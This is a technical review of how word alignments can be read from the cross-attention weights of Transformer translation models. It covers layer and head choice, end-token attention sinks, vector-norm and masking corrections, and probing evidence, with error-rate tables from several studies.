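Averaging the layers also reversed the ranking of the two decoding steps. With averaged layers, alignment with output had the lower error on all three language pairs, by 5.7 to 33.9 points. A researcher who compared the two steps only on averaged weights would have concluded that reading one step later was a mistake.

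Symmetrisation usually repairs many errors, but it did little for the averaged version of alignment with input. The French–English error was 60.5% in one direction, 46.9% in the other and 55.1% after merging, so the merged alignment was worse than the better single direction. One likely reason is that links off by one word lie next to correct links. For example, if both directions correctly link *ein* and *a*, and one also links *Schüler* to *a*, the wrong link is next to an accepted one, so grow-diagonal adds it if *Schüler* has no link yet.

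### Why the average picks the wrong word

An invented example shows how averaging can turn three correct layers into a wrong link. Take the step where *a* goes in and the decoder has to predict *student*. The source is *ein Schüler liest*, this time with its end token:

| Layer | *ein* | *Schüler* | *liest* | End token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
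| 3 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.05 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.37 | **0.42** | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Attention in layers 1 to 3 peaks on *ein*, the source word that the input word translates. Attention in layers 5 and 6 peaks on *Schüler*, the source word that the output word translates, and layer 4 shows a weaker tendency toward the same word. The average over the layers peaks on *Schüler*.

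Alignment with input treats this row as the alignment of *a*, so it wrongly links *a* to *Schüler*. Any of the three lowest layers alone would have linked it to *ein*. Alignment with output treats the same row as the alignment of *student*, for which *Schüler* is correct.

Three layers give more weight to *ein* and three to *Schüler*, but *Schüler* has the higher average because the deep layers are sharper, meaning that they concentrate more of their weight on one word. Layers 5 and 6 each give *Schüler* 0.70 more than *ein*, while layers 1 to 3 each give *ein* only 0.40 more than *Schüler*. If layers 5 and 6 were no sharper than the shallow layers, with 0.20 on *ein*, 0.60 on *Schüler* and 0.10 on each of the others, *ein* would average 0.42 and *Schüler* 0.37. Alignment with input would then be right and alignment with output wrong.

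In a real sentence, one row of the averaged attention weights may peak on the source of the input word and the next row on the source of the output word. No fixed choice of step then gets all the links right, even if each layer is perfectly consistent.

Sharper deep layers would also explain why averaging hurts alignment with input so much more. In the German–English models of Chen and colleagues, three of the six layers give a good alignment with input, so the average should have stayed fairly good if every layer had influenced it equally. But averaging hurt alignment with input most, so the deep layers seem to have a disproportionate influence.

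The results of Garg and colleagues fit this too. For German to English, averaging the weights over all layers gave an error of 55.8%, against 32.6% for layer 5. For Romanian to English and English to French, the average gave errors of 38.6% and 23.2%, only 5 to 6 points worse than layer 5, even though half of the layers in it have errors above 70% when read this way. The deep layers therefore don't always dominate the average.

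This is a guess, because none of these comparisons measures how sharp each layer is. The shallow layers might instead put more of their weight on the end token, which would leave less for the word they align.

The end token is a problem for averages because it can receive most of the attention. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Mutisya and Mugane, 2026) reports that in NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language translation model, the end token receives 78% to 87% of the cross-attention summed over all layers and heads for four African languages.

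If averaging fails mainly because it mixes two alignments, averaging only layers that agree should do less harm. For alignment with input, those would be layers 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues report results for single layers and for the average of all six, but not for averages of two to five layers. In some speech models, though, averaging layers improves the alignment.

### Different averages with similar names

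These papers use "average" and "mean" for different quantities, and mixing them up leads to wrong comparisons. The figures below are all for German to English and alignment with output:

| Label | What it refers to | AER |
|---|---|---|
| "layer average baseline" | the heads of layer 5, averaged | 32.6% |
| "average" | the attention weights of all layers, averaged | 55.8% |
| Naive-Att-LA | the attention weights of all layers, averaged | 40.9% |
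| "layer mean" | the error rates of all layers, averaged | 68.4% |

The first two labels come from Garg and colleagues. Their "layer average baseline" is the same method as Naive-Att and, despite its name, doesn't average across layers. Naive-Att-LA is the layer-averaged version that Chen and colleagues tested.

Kobayashi and colleagues report a "layer mean" error of 68.4%. This is the expected error from picking a layer at random, not the error of any actual alignment.

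The decoding step matters even though the layer mean is almost the same for alignment with input as for alignment with output. Moving one step later lowers the error in the shallow layers and raises it in the deep ones, and in these models the two changes happen to cancel. They don't quite cancel in the version with eight heads per layer, where the layer mean is 70.4% for output and 76.6% for input, although alignment with input is still better in the best layer.

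Averaging the layers' attention weights can give a lower or higher error rate than the mean of the layers' separate error rates, which is what a randomly chosen layer would give on average. For German to English, the six error rates from Garg and colleagues have a mean of 67.6%, close to the 68.4% above, but averaging the weights gives 55.8%. For Chen and colleagues' alignments with input, averaging the weights gives 54.7% from German to English, worse than the mean of 48.8%, and 46.2% from English to German, better than the mean of 53.6%.

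### The best layer changes with the model and its training

The findings that layer 3 is best for alignment with input and layer 5 for alignment with output come from small six-layer models, and the best layer varies even among those. When Kobayashi and colleagues used eight heads per layer instead of four, the best layer for alignment with input was 2 or 3, depending on the training run.

The word that a layer aligns can also change during training. Chen and colleagues scored a German-to-English model at successive stages. Early on, layers 3 and 4 aligned the input word, and layers 5 and 6 aligned the output word. As the translations improved, layer 4 switched to aligning the output word, while layers 1 and 2 began to align the input word. By the end, layer 6 had become worse at aligning the output word.

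Chen and colleagues suspect that layer 5 has found the right source word by then, so layer 6 can collect other information. Garg and colleagues had similarly suggested that the top layer builds on the alignment in the layer below. Neither group tested the idea.

Garg and colleagues got much worse alignments when they again read the penultimate layer, at the decoding step that outputs each word, in a larger model. They trained Transformers with 213 million parameters on 5.2 million German–English sentence pairs. The alignment error was 66.8% from German to English, about twice that of their smaller model. In the opposite direction, it fell to 42.7% in the fifth pass through the training data but ended at 66.5%.

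Garg and colleagues concluded that an earlier version of the model might be better for extracting alignments. They give no figures for the other layers. With more training, the alignment may have moved to a different layer, as it did in the model that Chen and colleagues followed, or weakened throughout the network.

In a deeper multilingual model, choosing the best layer did not help. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) compared a six-layer German-to-English model with M2M, a 12-layer model that translates between many languages. Raw attention weights in the best layer gave an error of 48.6% in the six-layer model and 96.4% in M2M. A method that measures how much each source word raises the model's score for the target word had an error of only 27.3% in M2M. M2M therefore does draw on the right source words, even though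 its largest attention weights are on other words. The comparison covers only alignment with output, so a shallow layer of M2M might still do better one step later.

The best layer also depends on what the aligner uses. *TransAlign* (2025) compares the internal vectors of a translation model's encoder instead of its attention weights, and the last layer is clearly the best for that method.

*Salute the Classic* (2024) also averages attention weights over all layers, in this case the 32 layers of a language model trained to translate. In its example, *Today, I'm going to the park*, nearly every piece of the translation attends most to the same German word, *in*. The paper concludes that extracting alignments from such a model's attention is not feasible. An average over 32 layers is weak evidence for this, since it can hide a few layers or heads that align well. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) scored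 each head of Google's Gemma separately and found useful alignments in a small number, concentrated in a limited region of the later layers.

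## Errors that remain: end tokens, vector norms and individual heads

Many errors remain even with the right decoding step and layer. In the six-layer models of 2020 and 2021, a large share of them occurred because the largest weight in a row often fell on the end token or the final full stop instead of on a word. These two tokens pass almost no information to the decoder, so an aligner can discount them without retraining the model.

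### Five types of error

Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained six-layer German-to-English models and sorted the alignment errors into five types. They grouped the end token and the final punctuation mark together as "final tokens".

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A word that has a translation links to a final token | *for*, instead of linking to *für* |
| A word with no direct translation links to a final token | *by* in *begin by thanking* |
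| A later piece of a split word links to a final token | *t* in *Burtone*, split into *bur*, *t* and *one* |
| A function word links to the source of the next content word | *a* in *a student* links to *Schüler* |
| A word links to some other wrong source word | *student* links to *liest* |

The examples with *for*, *by* and *Burtone* come from a sentence in the test set, and the other two are invented.

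The three error types that involve final tokens made up 60.6% of the errors for alignment with output and 38.7% for alignment with input, each measured in its best layer. Most errors for alignment with input therefore link a target word to the wrong ordinary word.

Mutisya and Mugane found that the end token also takes most of the cross-attention in a larger model, the 200-language NLLB-200. The words of the source sentence share only about 12%.

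### How a decoder skips the source

A head's weights always add up to 1, so the head cannot give every source word a weight of zero. Putting the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero has nearly the same effect, because the weighted sum of the values is then close to zero too. The layer adds that sum to the decoder's own vector, which stays almost unchanged, so the next word depends mainly on the target words so far.

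Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the end token's value vector had a length of almost zero in every head. When they repeated the training from five random starting points, the final full stop took over this role in one of the models.

Similarly, when Zenkel and colleagues blocked all attention to the end token, both in training and when reading alignments, their model put most of its attention on the final punctuation mark.

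The words that link to final tokens also fit this explanation. Ferrando and Costa-jussà counted how often a target word gave the final tokens more than half of its attention:

| Part of speech | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and postpositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

A preposition is often predictable from the words before it, as *for* is after *thanking*, while a number can rarely be guessed without the source. Nouns can be predictable too. After *ladies and*, the next word is almost certainly *gentlemen*, and the attention in that row goes largely to the final tokens.

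Chen, Sun and Liu (2020), in *Mask-Align*, suggest a different reason. Statistical aligners include an empty source word, NULL, to which they can link a target word that has no counterpart. A translation Transformer has no such word, so the end token or the full stop may serve the same purpose.

This probably explains some of the links, such as the one for *by*, but not why nouns, which usually have a counterpart, link to final tokens more than twice as often as determiners, which often lack one. Predictability explains the link for *gentlemen* better. It also explains the links for the later pieces of split words, which raise the rate for nouns and names.

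In a 2022 paper, Ferrando and colleagues compared the attention on the end token with the share of a layer's result that comes from the decoder's own vector. The two correlated strongly in almost every layer, which they took as proof that the model uses final tokens to skip the source. But some correlation is inevitable, because the source contributes less when a head puts more weight on a vector of almost zero length. The part-of-speech figures are better evidence, because they show that the model skips the source where the source is least needed.

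The same pattern appears outside translation. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that tokens with very large attention weights have unusually small value vectors in the text encoder BERT, image models, and language models such as Llama and OLMo. One remedy in the survey, softmax-1, adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax so the weights can sum to less than 1. It cut the attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

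### Ranking source words by vector norm

A large attention weight can multiply a vector of almost zero length, so the weight alone does not show how much a source word contributes. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore rank source words by the length, or norm, of the vector each one adds to the attention output.

For one head, let $x_j$ be the encoder's vector for source word $j$ and $\alpha_{i,j}$ the weight that row $i$ gives it. The head turns each $x_j$ into a value vector, takes the weighted sum, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W^O$:

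$$y_i = \left(\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,(x_j W^V + b^V)\right) W^O$$

Matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, so $W^O$ can move inside:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

The output is now a sum with one vector per source word. Word $j$ contributes $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$, and because the weight is positive, the norm of this vector is $\alpha_{i,j}\,\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$. Ranking source words by this norm, rather than by weight alone, also takes $\lVert f(x_j) \rVert$ into account.

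In a layer with several heads, the method adds up each source word's vectors over the heads $h$ before measuring the length. Alignment with output then links target word $i$ to

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j \left\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j) \right\rVert$$

and alignment with input does the same with row $i+1$.

An invented row for the word *reads* shows the difference:

| | *ein* | *Schüler* | *liest* | End token |
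|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | **0.60** |
| Length of the transformed vector | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.06 |

The end token has the largest weight but the smallest product, so ranking by norm links *reads* to *liest*.

On the German-to-English test set, using vector norms lowered the AER from 29.8% to 25.0% for alignment with input, and from 47.7% to 41.4% for alignment with output. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the end token.

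Vector norms can also correct for common words that receive too much attention. In an example from Chen, Sun and Liu, *der* in the German phrase *in der Welt* ("in the world") receives a large attention weight, which wrongly links the English *in* to it. The value vector of *der* has a norm of 5.2, compared with 11.7 for the German *in* and 15.0 for *Welt*, so multiplying each weight by the norm would lower the score of *der* relative to the other two words.

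Adjusting for vector norms could also make alignments worse. Kobayashi and colleagues found that more common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors in BERT (a rank correlation of 0.75). If translation models share this pattern, the adjustment will sometimes rule out a correct link to a common word.

A norm also ignores direction. A source word can contribute a long vector that points away from the sum and is cancelled by the others. Ferrando and colleagues address this by comparing each source word's vector $T_j$ with the layer's full result $\tilde{y}$. They score word $j$ in proportion to

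$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y} - T_j \rVert_1\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. The score is high if $T_j$ alone comes close to the full result, and zero if it is no closer than a zero vector would be. For alignment with output in layer 5, this method had an AER of 38.8%, against 41.4% for norms.

### Masking the final tokens

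A simpler correction is to set the weights on the end token and the final punctuation mark to zero, then link each target word to the source word with the largest remaining weight. With this mask, Ferrando and Costa-jussà lowered the AER to 23.5% for alignment with input and 39.3% for alignment with output.

Masking the end token can also make an alignment worse. In a sentence with ten target words and ten sure links, one per word, suppose the aligner gets nine links right and links the tenth word to the end token. Kobayashi and colleagues count that word as unaligned, so the AER is 5.3%. Masking forces the word to link to something else, which lowers the AER to 0 if the new link is right and raises it to 10% if it is wrong. Masking therefore helps only if the next-largest weight is right about half the time or more.

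A row can put most of its weight on a final token and still give the correct source word more weight than any other word. The measured gains show that this happens often.

Final tokens are involved in 60.6% of the errors for alignment with output, but masking them lowers the AER by less than a fifth. Many of the affected words presumably get another wrong link instead. For words with no counterpart, masking can only make the alignment worse, because a link to the end token was the closest to a correct answer.

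Masking the source full stop also prevents the translation's full stop from linking to it. A simple rule could restore this link.

Chen, Sun and Liu saw a larger effect in a different kind of model, which hides each target word and predicts it from the source and all the other target words. It can therefore align words but can't translate in the usual way. On German–English, ignoring the weights on the source's end punctuation lowered the AER from 27.2% to 17.7%.

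They also added the missing NULL word to the model. Their "leaky attention" adds an extra position, with its own learned key and value, that can absorb unneeded attention weight. They ignore this position when reading the links. The AER was then 17.2% with the end punctuation and 17.4% without it, so the full stop no longer received stray links.

However, the extra empty position alone did not fix alignment with output in a model that predicts words from left to right. The AER was 28.4% without it and 28.3% with it.

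### Weighting the heads

A plain average of a layer's heads counts a head that aligns well no more than one that does not. Ferrando and Costa-jussà instead weight each head by how strongly it affects the prediction. For head $h$, they measure how much the probability of the target word $y_t$ would respond to small changes in the head's value vectors:

$$c_h = \sum_j \left\lVert \nabla_{v^h_j}\, P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \right\rVert$$

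Here $v^h_j$ is head $h$'s value vector for source word $j$, $y_{<t}$ is the translation so far, and $x$ is the source sentence. Dividing each $c_h$ by the sum over all heads gives weights $C_h$ that add up to 1. The target word then links to the source word with the largest weighted average, $\sum_h C_h\, \alpha^h_{t,j}$.

This requires computing gradients for every target word, whereas norms and masking need only a normal pass through the model. It also helps less. All the results below are for German to English, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

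| Method | AER, input | AER, output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 29.8 ± 3.7% | 47.7 ± 1.7% |
| Weighted heads | 27.1 ± 2.0% | 47.6 ± 1.6% |
| Vector norms | 25.0 ± 1.5% | 41.4 ± 1.4% |
| Masked final tokens | 23.5 ± 1.1% | 39.3 ± 1.5% |
| Weighted heads and masked final tokens | 22.1 ± 1.2% | 38.5 ± 1.7% |

Weighting the heads improves alignment with input by 2.7 points and barely improves alignment with output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà explain that heads in the early layers are more specialised, while heads in the last layers behave more alike, so their weights matter less.

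For alignment with input, the better methods differ by about as much as repeated runs do, so it is uncertain whether norms or masking works better. The gap between the two readings is much clearer, because alignment with output has a higher error even with both corrections than alignment with input has with plain weights. Final tokens explain part of the error in each reading, but they don't explain why reading the weights one step later works better.

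Masking also reduces the standard deviation for alignment with input from 3.7 to 1.1 points, so much of the variation between runs seems to come from how each model treats its final tokens. A model that uses the full stop to skip the source would score especially badly with plain weights, because links to the full stop count as errors, while links to the end token are ignored.

### More heads, and the largest norms

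Norms make a bigger difference in models with more heads, as the eight-head models of Kobayashi and colleagues show:

| Heads per layer | Weights, input | Norms, input | Weights, output | Norms, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.8 ± 3.7% | 25.0 ± 1.5% | 47.7 ± 1.7% | 41.4 ± 1.4% |
| 8 | 38.7 ± 8.9% | 26.3 ± 1.9% | 49.3 ± 1.2% | 43.4 ± 0.8% |

For alignment with input, doubling the number of heads raised the error by 8.9 points with plain weights but by only 1.3 with norms. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that the larger model has more heads that do not align words. A plain average gives these heads the same influence as the others. With norms, a head with short vectors has little influence, so the method corrects for uninformative heads as well as uninformative tokens.

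Norms also differ between whole layers. For alignment with input, the layer with the largest average norm had an AER of 25.0%, the same as the best layer. For alignment with output, the layer with the largest average norm had an AER of 83.0%, about twice the best layer's 41.4%.

Kobayashi and colleagues left this contrast for future work, but the relationship between decoding step and layer can explain it. The largest norms are in a shallow layer, which aligns the input word and so gives poor alignments when read at the output step.

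Individual heads show the same contrast. In one of the four-head models, heads with larger norms tended to have lower error for alignment with input (rank correlation −0.44) and higher error for alignment with output (0.56).

A single head can align words as well as a whole layer, but choosing it by its norm is risky. For alignment with the input word, the head with the largest average norm had an AER between 23.6% and 25.7% in four of five runs, but 77.5% in the fifth. Choosing the head this way was more reliable in the eight-head models, with an AER of 24.9 ± 1.7%. Some heads align with the input word and others with the output word, so a head with large norms can be the wrong one to use.

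### Why papers disagree on the same test set

Chen and colleagues report much lower errors from German to English than Kobayashi and colleagues do: 20.9% against 29.8% for alignment with input, and 33.3% against 47.7% for alignment with output. The two groups used the same model configuration, test sentences and number of subword merges.

The most likely reason is the end token, which Kobayashi and colleagues kept as a possible link. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept it, so this explanation is an inference.

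When Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied their mask to Kobayashi and colleagues' implementation, it closed 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between the two groups for alignment with input, and 8.4 points of the 14.4-point gap for alignment with output. This supports attributing much of the gap to the end token, but the test is not exact because the mask also removes the final punctuation mark.

Subword merging is another possible reason. Kobayashi and colleagues use a rule that gives each target word at most one link, while the rule that Garg and colleagues and Zenkel and colleagues use can give a split word several links. Chen and colleagues don't describe their rule, although they use scripts from Zenkel and colleagues for symmetrisation. None of these papers measures how much the choice of rule changes the AER.

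Random variation between training runs could explain some of the gap for alignment with input, where 20.9% is 2.4 standard deviations below the average of 29.8%, but not the gap for alignment with output, where 33.3% is more than eight standard deviations below 47.7%.

Training length also differed. Chen and colleagues stopped after at most 50,000 updates, while Kobayashi and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through the data and kept the version that translated best. This could matter because the alignment moves between layers during training, but neither group tested how training length affects the gap.

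Ding and colleagues report a higher figure, 53.4% for alignment with output, because they read the final layer, which aligns worse than the one below it.

Even GIZA++ has a German-to-English error of 21.0% according to Zenkel and colleagues and 18.8% according to Chen and colleagues. Splitting words into pieces may partly explain the difference, since Garg and colleagues found that it helps statistical aligners too. The best corrected alignment with input has an error of 22.1%, which is 1.1 or 3.3 points worse than GIZA++, depending on the figure used.

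## What the shallow and deep layers encode

Chen and colleagues concluded from their error rates that an ordinary translation Transformer has "captured alignment information in an implicit way". This could mean that the alignment can be read from the weights, or that the model relies on the alignment to translate. The error rates are good evidence for the first claim, because picking the largest weight in a row requires no training on alignments, but the second claim needs other evidence. The error rates also don't explain why a shallow layer would attend to the source of a word that the decoder has already received.

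### Which word a decoder vector represents

Chen and colleagues suspected that the decoder's vectors, especially in the lower layers, represent the input word better than the output word. They tested this with a probe, a small model trained to extract one kind of information from another model's vectors.

The method comes from Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, who applied it to BERT. For decoding step $i$ and layer $l$, the probe learns a map $g_l$ from the decoder's vector $z^l_i$ to the space of word embeddings. It then finds the word in the same target sentence whose embedding $e(y_k)$ is closest to the result:

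$$\hat{k} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{k}\; \mathrm{dist}\!\left(g_l(z^l_i),\, e(y_k)\right)$$

The probe correctly identifies the input word if $\hat{k} = i-1$. When the same procedure is used to identify the output word, it succeeds if $\hat{k} = i$. At step 2 of *a student reads*, the input word is *a* and the output word is *student*.

Chen and colleagues tried three maps on German–English: leaving the vector unchanged, a linear map, and a small non-linear network. The non-linear map identified more than 98% of the input words in every layer. For output words, the best layer reached only 83.5%, and the bottom layers did poorly with all three maps.

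The 98% is close to what the architecture guarantees. Each layer adds its results to the decoder's vector instead of replacing it, so the input word's embedding remains part of the sum. The probe also chooses only among the words of one sentence, not the whole vocabulary.

A word can be recovered from its vector without dominating it. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of the words from BERT's last-layer vectors with a linear map. Yet the median contribution of a word to its own vector in that layer was only 10.7%, and for 30% of the vectors some other word contributed more.

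A different factor limits the 83.5%. The model sometimes does not predict the output word, so the vector does not contain that word and a probe cannot find it.

Probes can also mislead. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a non-linear probe may score well by memorising patterns in its training data, so researchers compare it with a control task that only memorising can solve. Chen and colleagues report no such control. The gap between input and output words is safer evidence than either percentage, because the same kind of map produced both. A low score is also weak evidence, because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, the information may still be there in another form when a linear probe fails.

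The probe measures what a vector contains, not where attention goes. In layer 6, it still identifies more than 98% of the input words, but alignment with input has an error of 81.5% from German to English. The probe therefore helps explain why shallow layers cannot align the output word, but not why deep layers stop aligning the input word, which their vectors still contain.

### Where the next word appears

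Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, measured how well each layer predicts the next target word out of the whole vocabulary. They froze a six-layer English-to-German model, trained a linear map on one layer's output, and passed the result to the model's own output classifier. They then repeated the test while skipping that layer's self-attention or cross-attention:

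| Decoder layer | Next word correct | Loss without self-attention | Loss without cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 13.7% | – | – |
| 1 | 20.5% | 3.1 points | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 26.1% | 5.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 3 | 34.1% | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 4 | 55.0% | 15.6 points | 19.7 points |
| 5 | 66.1% | 3.5 points | 10.3 points |
| 6 | 70.8% | 0.7 points | 1.8 points |

The largest gain, 20.9 points, comes in layer 4. Layer 4 is also where the alignment error with output falls by more than 50 points in the models of Garg and colleagues. Cross-attention matters most in layers 4 and 5, and a Czech-to-English model shows the same pattern. Both results fit the idea that these layers look up the source of the next word.

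Cross-attention in layers 1 to 3 may still be useful despite the small losses there, because the test measures only what a layer adds to its own prediction of the next word. If a shallow layer collects source information that a deeper layer uses, the loss would not appear in the shallow layer's row.

Xu and colleagues also tested the encoder, whose vectors are in source order. To put them in target order, they combined the decoder's 48 attention tables $A_n$, using learned weights $p_n$ that add up to 1, and multiplied the result by the encoder vectors $E$:

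$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{48} p_n A_n, \qquad T = A^{\top} E$$

Here each $A_n$ has one row per source word and one column per target word, so $T$ has one row per target word. A linear map and the frozen classifier then predict a word from each row. The prediction was correct 40.7% of the time for the source embeddings and 49.2% for the top encoder layer, more than the decoder reaches by layer 3. With a randomly initialised encoder, accuracy was 23.7% for both. Some of the score therefore comes from the probe and the attention tables, but the trained encoder adds a great deal.

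They then translated with the encoder alone, replacing each source word in place. This scored 48.6 on BLEU-1, which compares only single words, against 62.0 for the full model. On BLEU, which also measures word order, it scored 13.5 against 33.3. The encoder has already done part of the word translation, and much of the decoder's remaining work is to select which source word comes next.

### How the pattern forms in training

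The split between shallow and deep layers develops during training. In the German-to-English model that Chen and colleagues followed, alignment of the input word moved to lower layers, which left layer 4 free to align the next word.

Other studies also find stages in training. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021), in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, find that translation models first learn which word sequences are likely in the target language, then come close to translating word by word, and learn complicated reordering last. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the source sentence's influence falls at first, while the model concentrates on fewer words, and rises later in training.

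Layer 4 may switch when the model learns to reorder, since choosing the next source word is a reordering decision. This is speculative, because none of these studies tracked both the layers' alignments and the stages of learning in the same model.

### Current-word heads and next-word heads

The evidence so far concerns whole layers. In *A Closer Look at Transformer Attention for Multilingual Translation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined individual heads in Transformers with six decoder layers and eight heads per layer. They trained a separate model for each direction between English and German, French or Romanian. They also trained one multilingual model for all six directions and fine-tuned a copy of it for each direction.

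For every cross-attention head, they checked how often the largest weight fell on the source word that human annotators had linked to a given target word. They did this for the current target word, which is the decoder's input, and for the next one, which is its output. They counted only content words, because function words such as *the* often have no clear counterpart. The accuracies are therefore probably higher than they would be for all words, and they can't be converted into AERs.

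In the models for single directions, the results were:

| Direction | Best head, current word | Best head, next word | At least one head in layer 5 correct, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 89% | 80% | 96.8% |
| French to English | 88% | 83% | 97.2% |
| Romanian to English | 89% | 79% | 94.7% |
| English to German | 90% | 81% | 96.7% |
| English to French | 82% | 79% | 95.9% |
| English to Romanian | 87% | 78% | 94.3% |

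Zhang and colleagues number layers from zero, so the layer they call the 4th is layer 5 in this report. In the smaller models, alignment with output works best in this same layer.

In the fine-tuned models, four heads align the current word: one in layer 1, one in layer 2 and two in layer 3. Eleven heads align the next word: one in layer 3, two in layer 4, five in layer 5 and three in layer 6. The boundary between current-word and next-word heads is in the same place as in the error rates of Chen and colleagues, but it is not sharp, since layer 3 contains both kinds.

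Different accuracy thresholds inflate the gap between the four current-word heads and the eleven next-word heads. A current-word head had to exceed 80% accuracy in at least one direction, but a next-word head only had to exceed 70%. At 80%, only two or three of the eleven next-word heads would remain.

The fine-tuned models mostly use the same heads for all six directions. Zhang and colleagues found this surprising for next-word heads, because word order differs between languages. The models all started from the same multilingual model, so separately trained models might not use the same heads.

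In the single-direction models, the best current-word head beats the best next-word head by 3 to 10 points. After fine-tuning, the gap is 1 to 9 points, and from French to English the two heads score 84% and 83%. So before the decoder receives a content word, a good deep head can find its source almost as reliably as a good shallow head can afterwards.

Function words and the averaging of good heads with bad ones may therefore explain part of the large gap in AER between the two readings. Consistent with this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that prepositions often link to the end token or the full stop, and that such links cause more of the errors in alignment with output.

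### Whether the deep heads cooperate

At least one head in layer 5 points to the source of the next word 94% to 97% of the time, though no single head does so nearly as often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the heads complement each other by covering different options for what to translate next. For *Gestern las ein Schüler*, one head might point to *Gestern*, for a translation that starts with *Yesterday*, and another to *ein*, for one that starts with *A*.

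The high percentages don't show this by themselves, because at least one of eight heads is more likely to be right than a single head. In the fine-tuned German-to-English model, the five next-word heads in layer 5 are right 78%, 78%, 66%, 67% and 82% of the time. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong for about 0.1% of words. But all eight heads in the layer are wrong for 3.2%, so the heads tend to fail on the same words.

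Zhang and colleagues base their argument on changes during fine-tuning. The best next-word head became less accurate in four translation directions and stayed the same in two, while the share of words that at least one head got right rose in five of the six. This would be expected if the heads were specialising in different options. But the best heads lost only 1 or 2 points, and the share rose by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Without repeated training runs, changes this small could be due to chance.

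A more direct test would check whether the heads that miss the annotated word point to words that another good translation would render next. If they do, some of the errors in alignment with output reflect reasonable alternatives to the translation in the test set. An aligner can't reach the 94% to 97%, however, because it would have to pick the right head for each word.

### A proposed division of labour

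According to Zhang and colleagues, the shallow heads first retrieve the source context of the current target word, and the deep heads then use it to predict the next target word.

The first step is useful because the decoder's self-attention covers only the words to the left. The encoder processes the whole source sentence, so each source word's vector also reflects what follows it. For example, the word *bank* alone could mean a riverside or a financial institution. If the decoder has just received *bank* and the shallow heads point to the German *Ufer*, which means only a riverside, the decoder gets the right sense along with its context. The first step may also help the decoder keep track of what it has already translated.

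This explanation assumes that a source word's vector contains its context. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, found evidence for this in a German-to-English Transformer. They found that when the model translated an ambiguous noun, the noun received more attention than nouns usually do (0.74 against 0.69). They had expected attention to spread to the neighbouring words, which reveal the noun's meaning, and concluded that the encoder had already stored the necessary context in the noun's vector.

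Tang and colleagues also measured attention in each layer, at the step that outputs each word. In a model with eight layers, the weight on the aligned source word rose until layer 5 and then fell. In a six-layer version, it peaked in layer 4. They took this to mean that the first layers gradually learn to align and that the last ones collect context. In layer 8, for example, the step that produces *job* also attends to *garantiert* ("guarantees") and *Leuten* ("people"), which help settle the meaning of *Stelle*.

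Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On the Sub-Layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder* that lower layers gather source context while higher layers align source and target words. For each layer, they measured the share of source words that had received an alignment link in that layer or any layer below it. This share rose quickly in the lower layers, although the links there were poor.

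Both studies read alignments only at the output step. The shallow links that looked poor there may have been correct links for the previous word, which is the decoder's input at that step. If so, the shallow layers gather more specific context than either study suggested. This would not explain the last layers of Tang and colleagues' model, which attend to words, such as *Leuten*, that are not the source of the input word either.

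The second step also depends on the earlier target words, which help the decoder choose the next source word. The decoder accesses these words through self-attention. When Yang and colleagues removed self-attention from an English-to-German decoder, alignment error rose from 37% to 54% and BLEU fell from 27.5 to 22.8.

### Whether the model needs these heads

A head can attend to the right source word even if the model doesn't depend on that head. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) shows the same problem for probes, which can recover information that a model doesn't need for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore removes the information and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The equivalent for attention is to remove or replace heads and measure the change.

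The decoder needs learned cross-attention. *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaced it with fixed weights centred on roughly the same relative position in the source sentence. On a small English-to-German dataset, this lowered BLEU from 30.3 to 21.1, whereas fixing only the self-attention did not lower it. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed heads from a trained model and found that translation quality collapsed once more than 60% of the cross-attention heads were gone, but remained reasonable with only 20% of the self-attention heads left.

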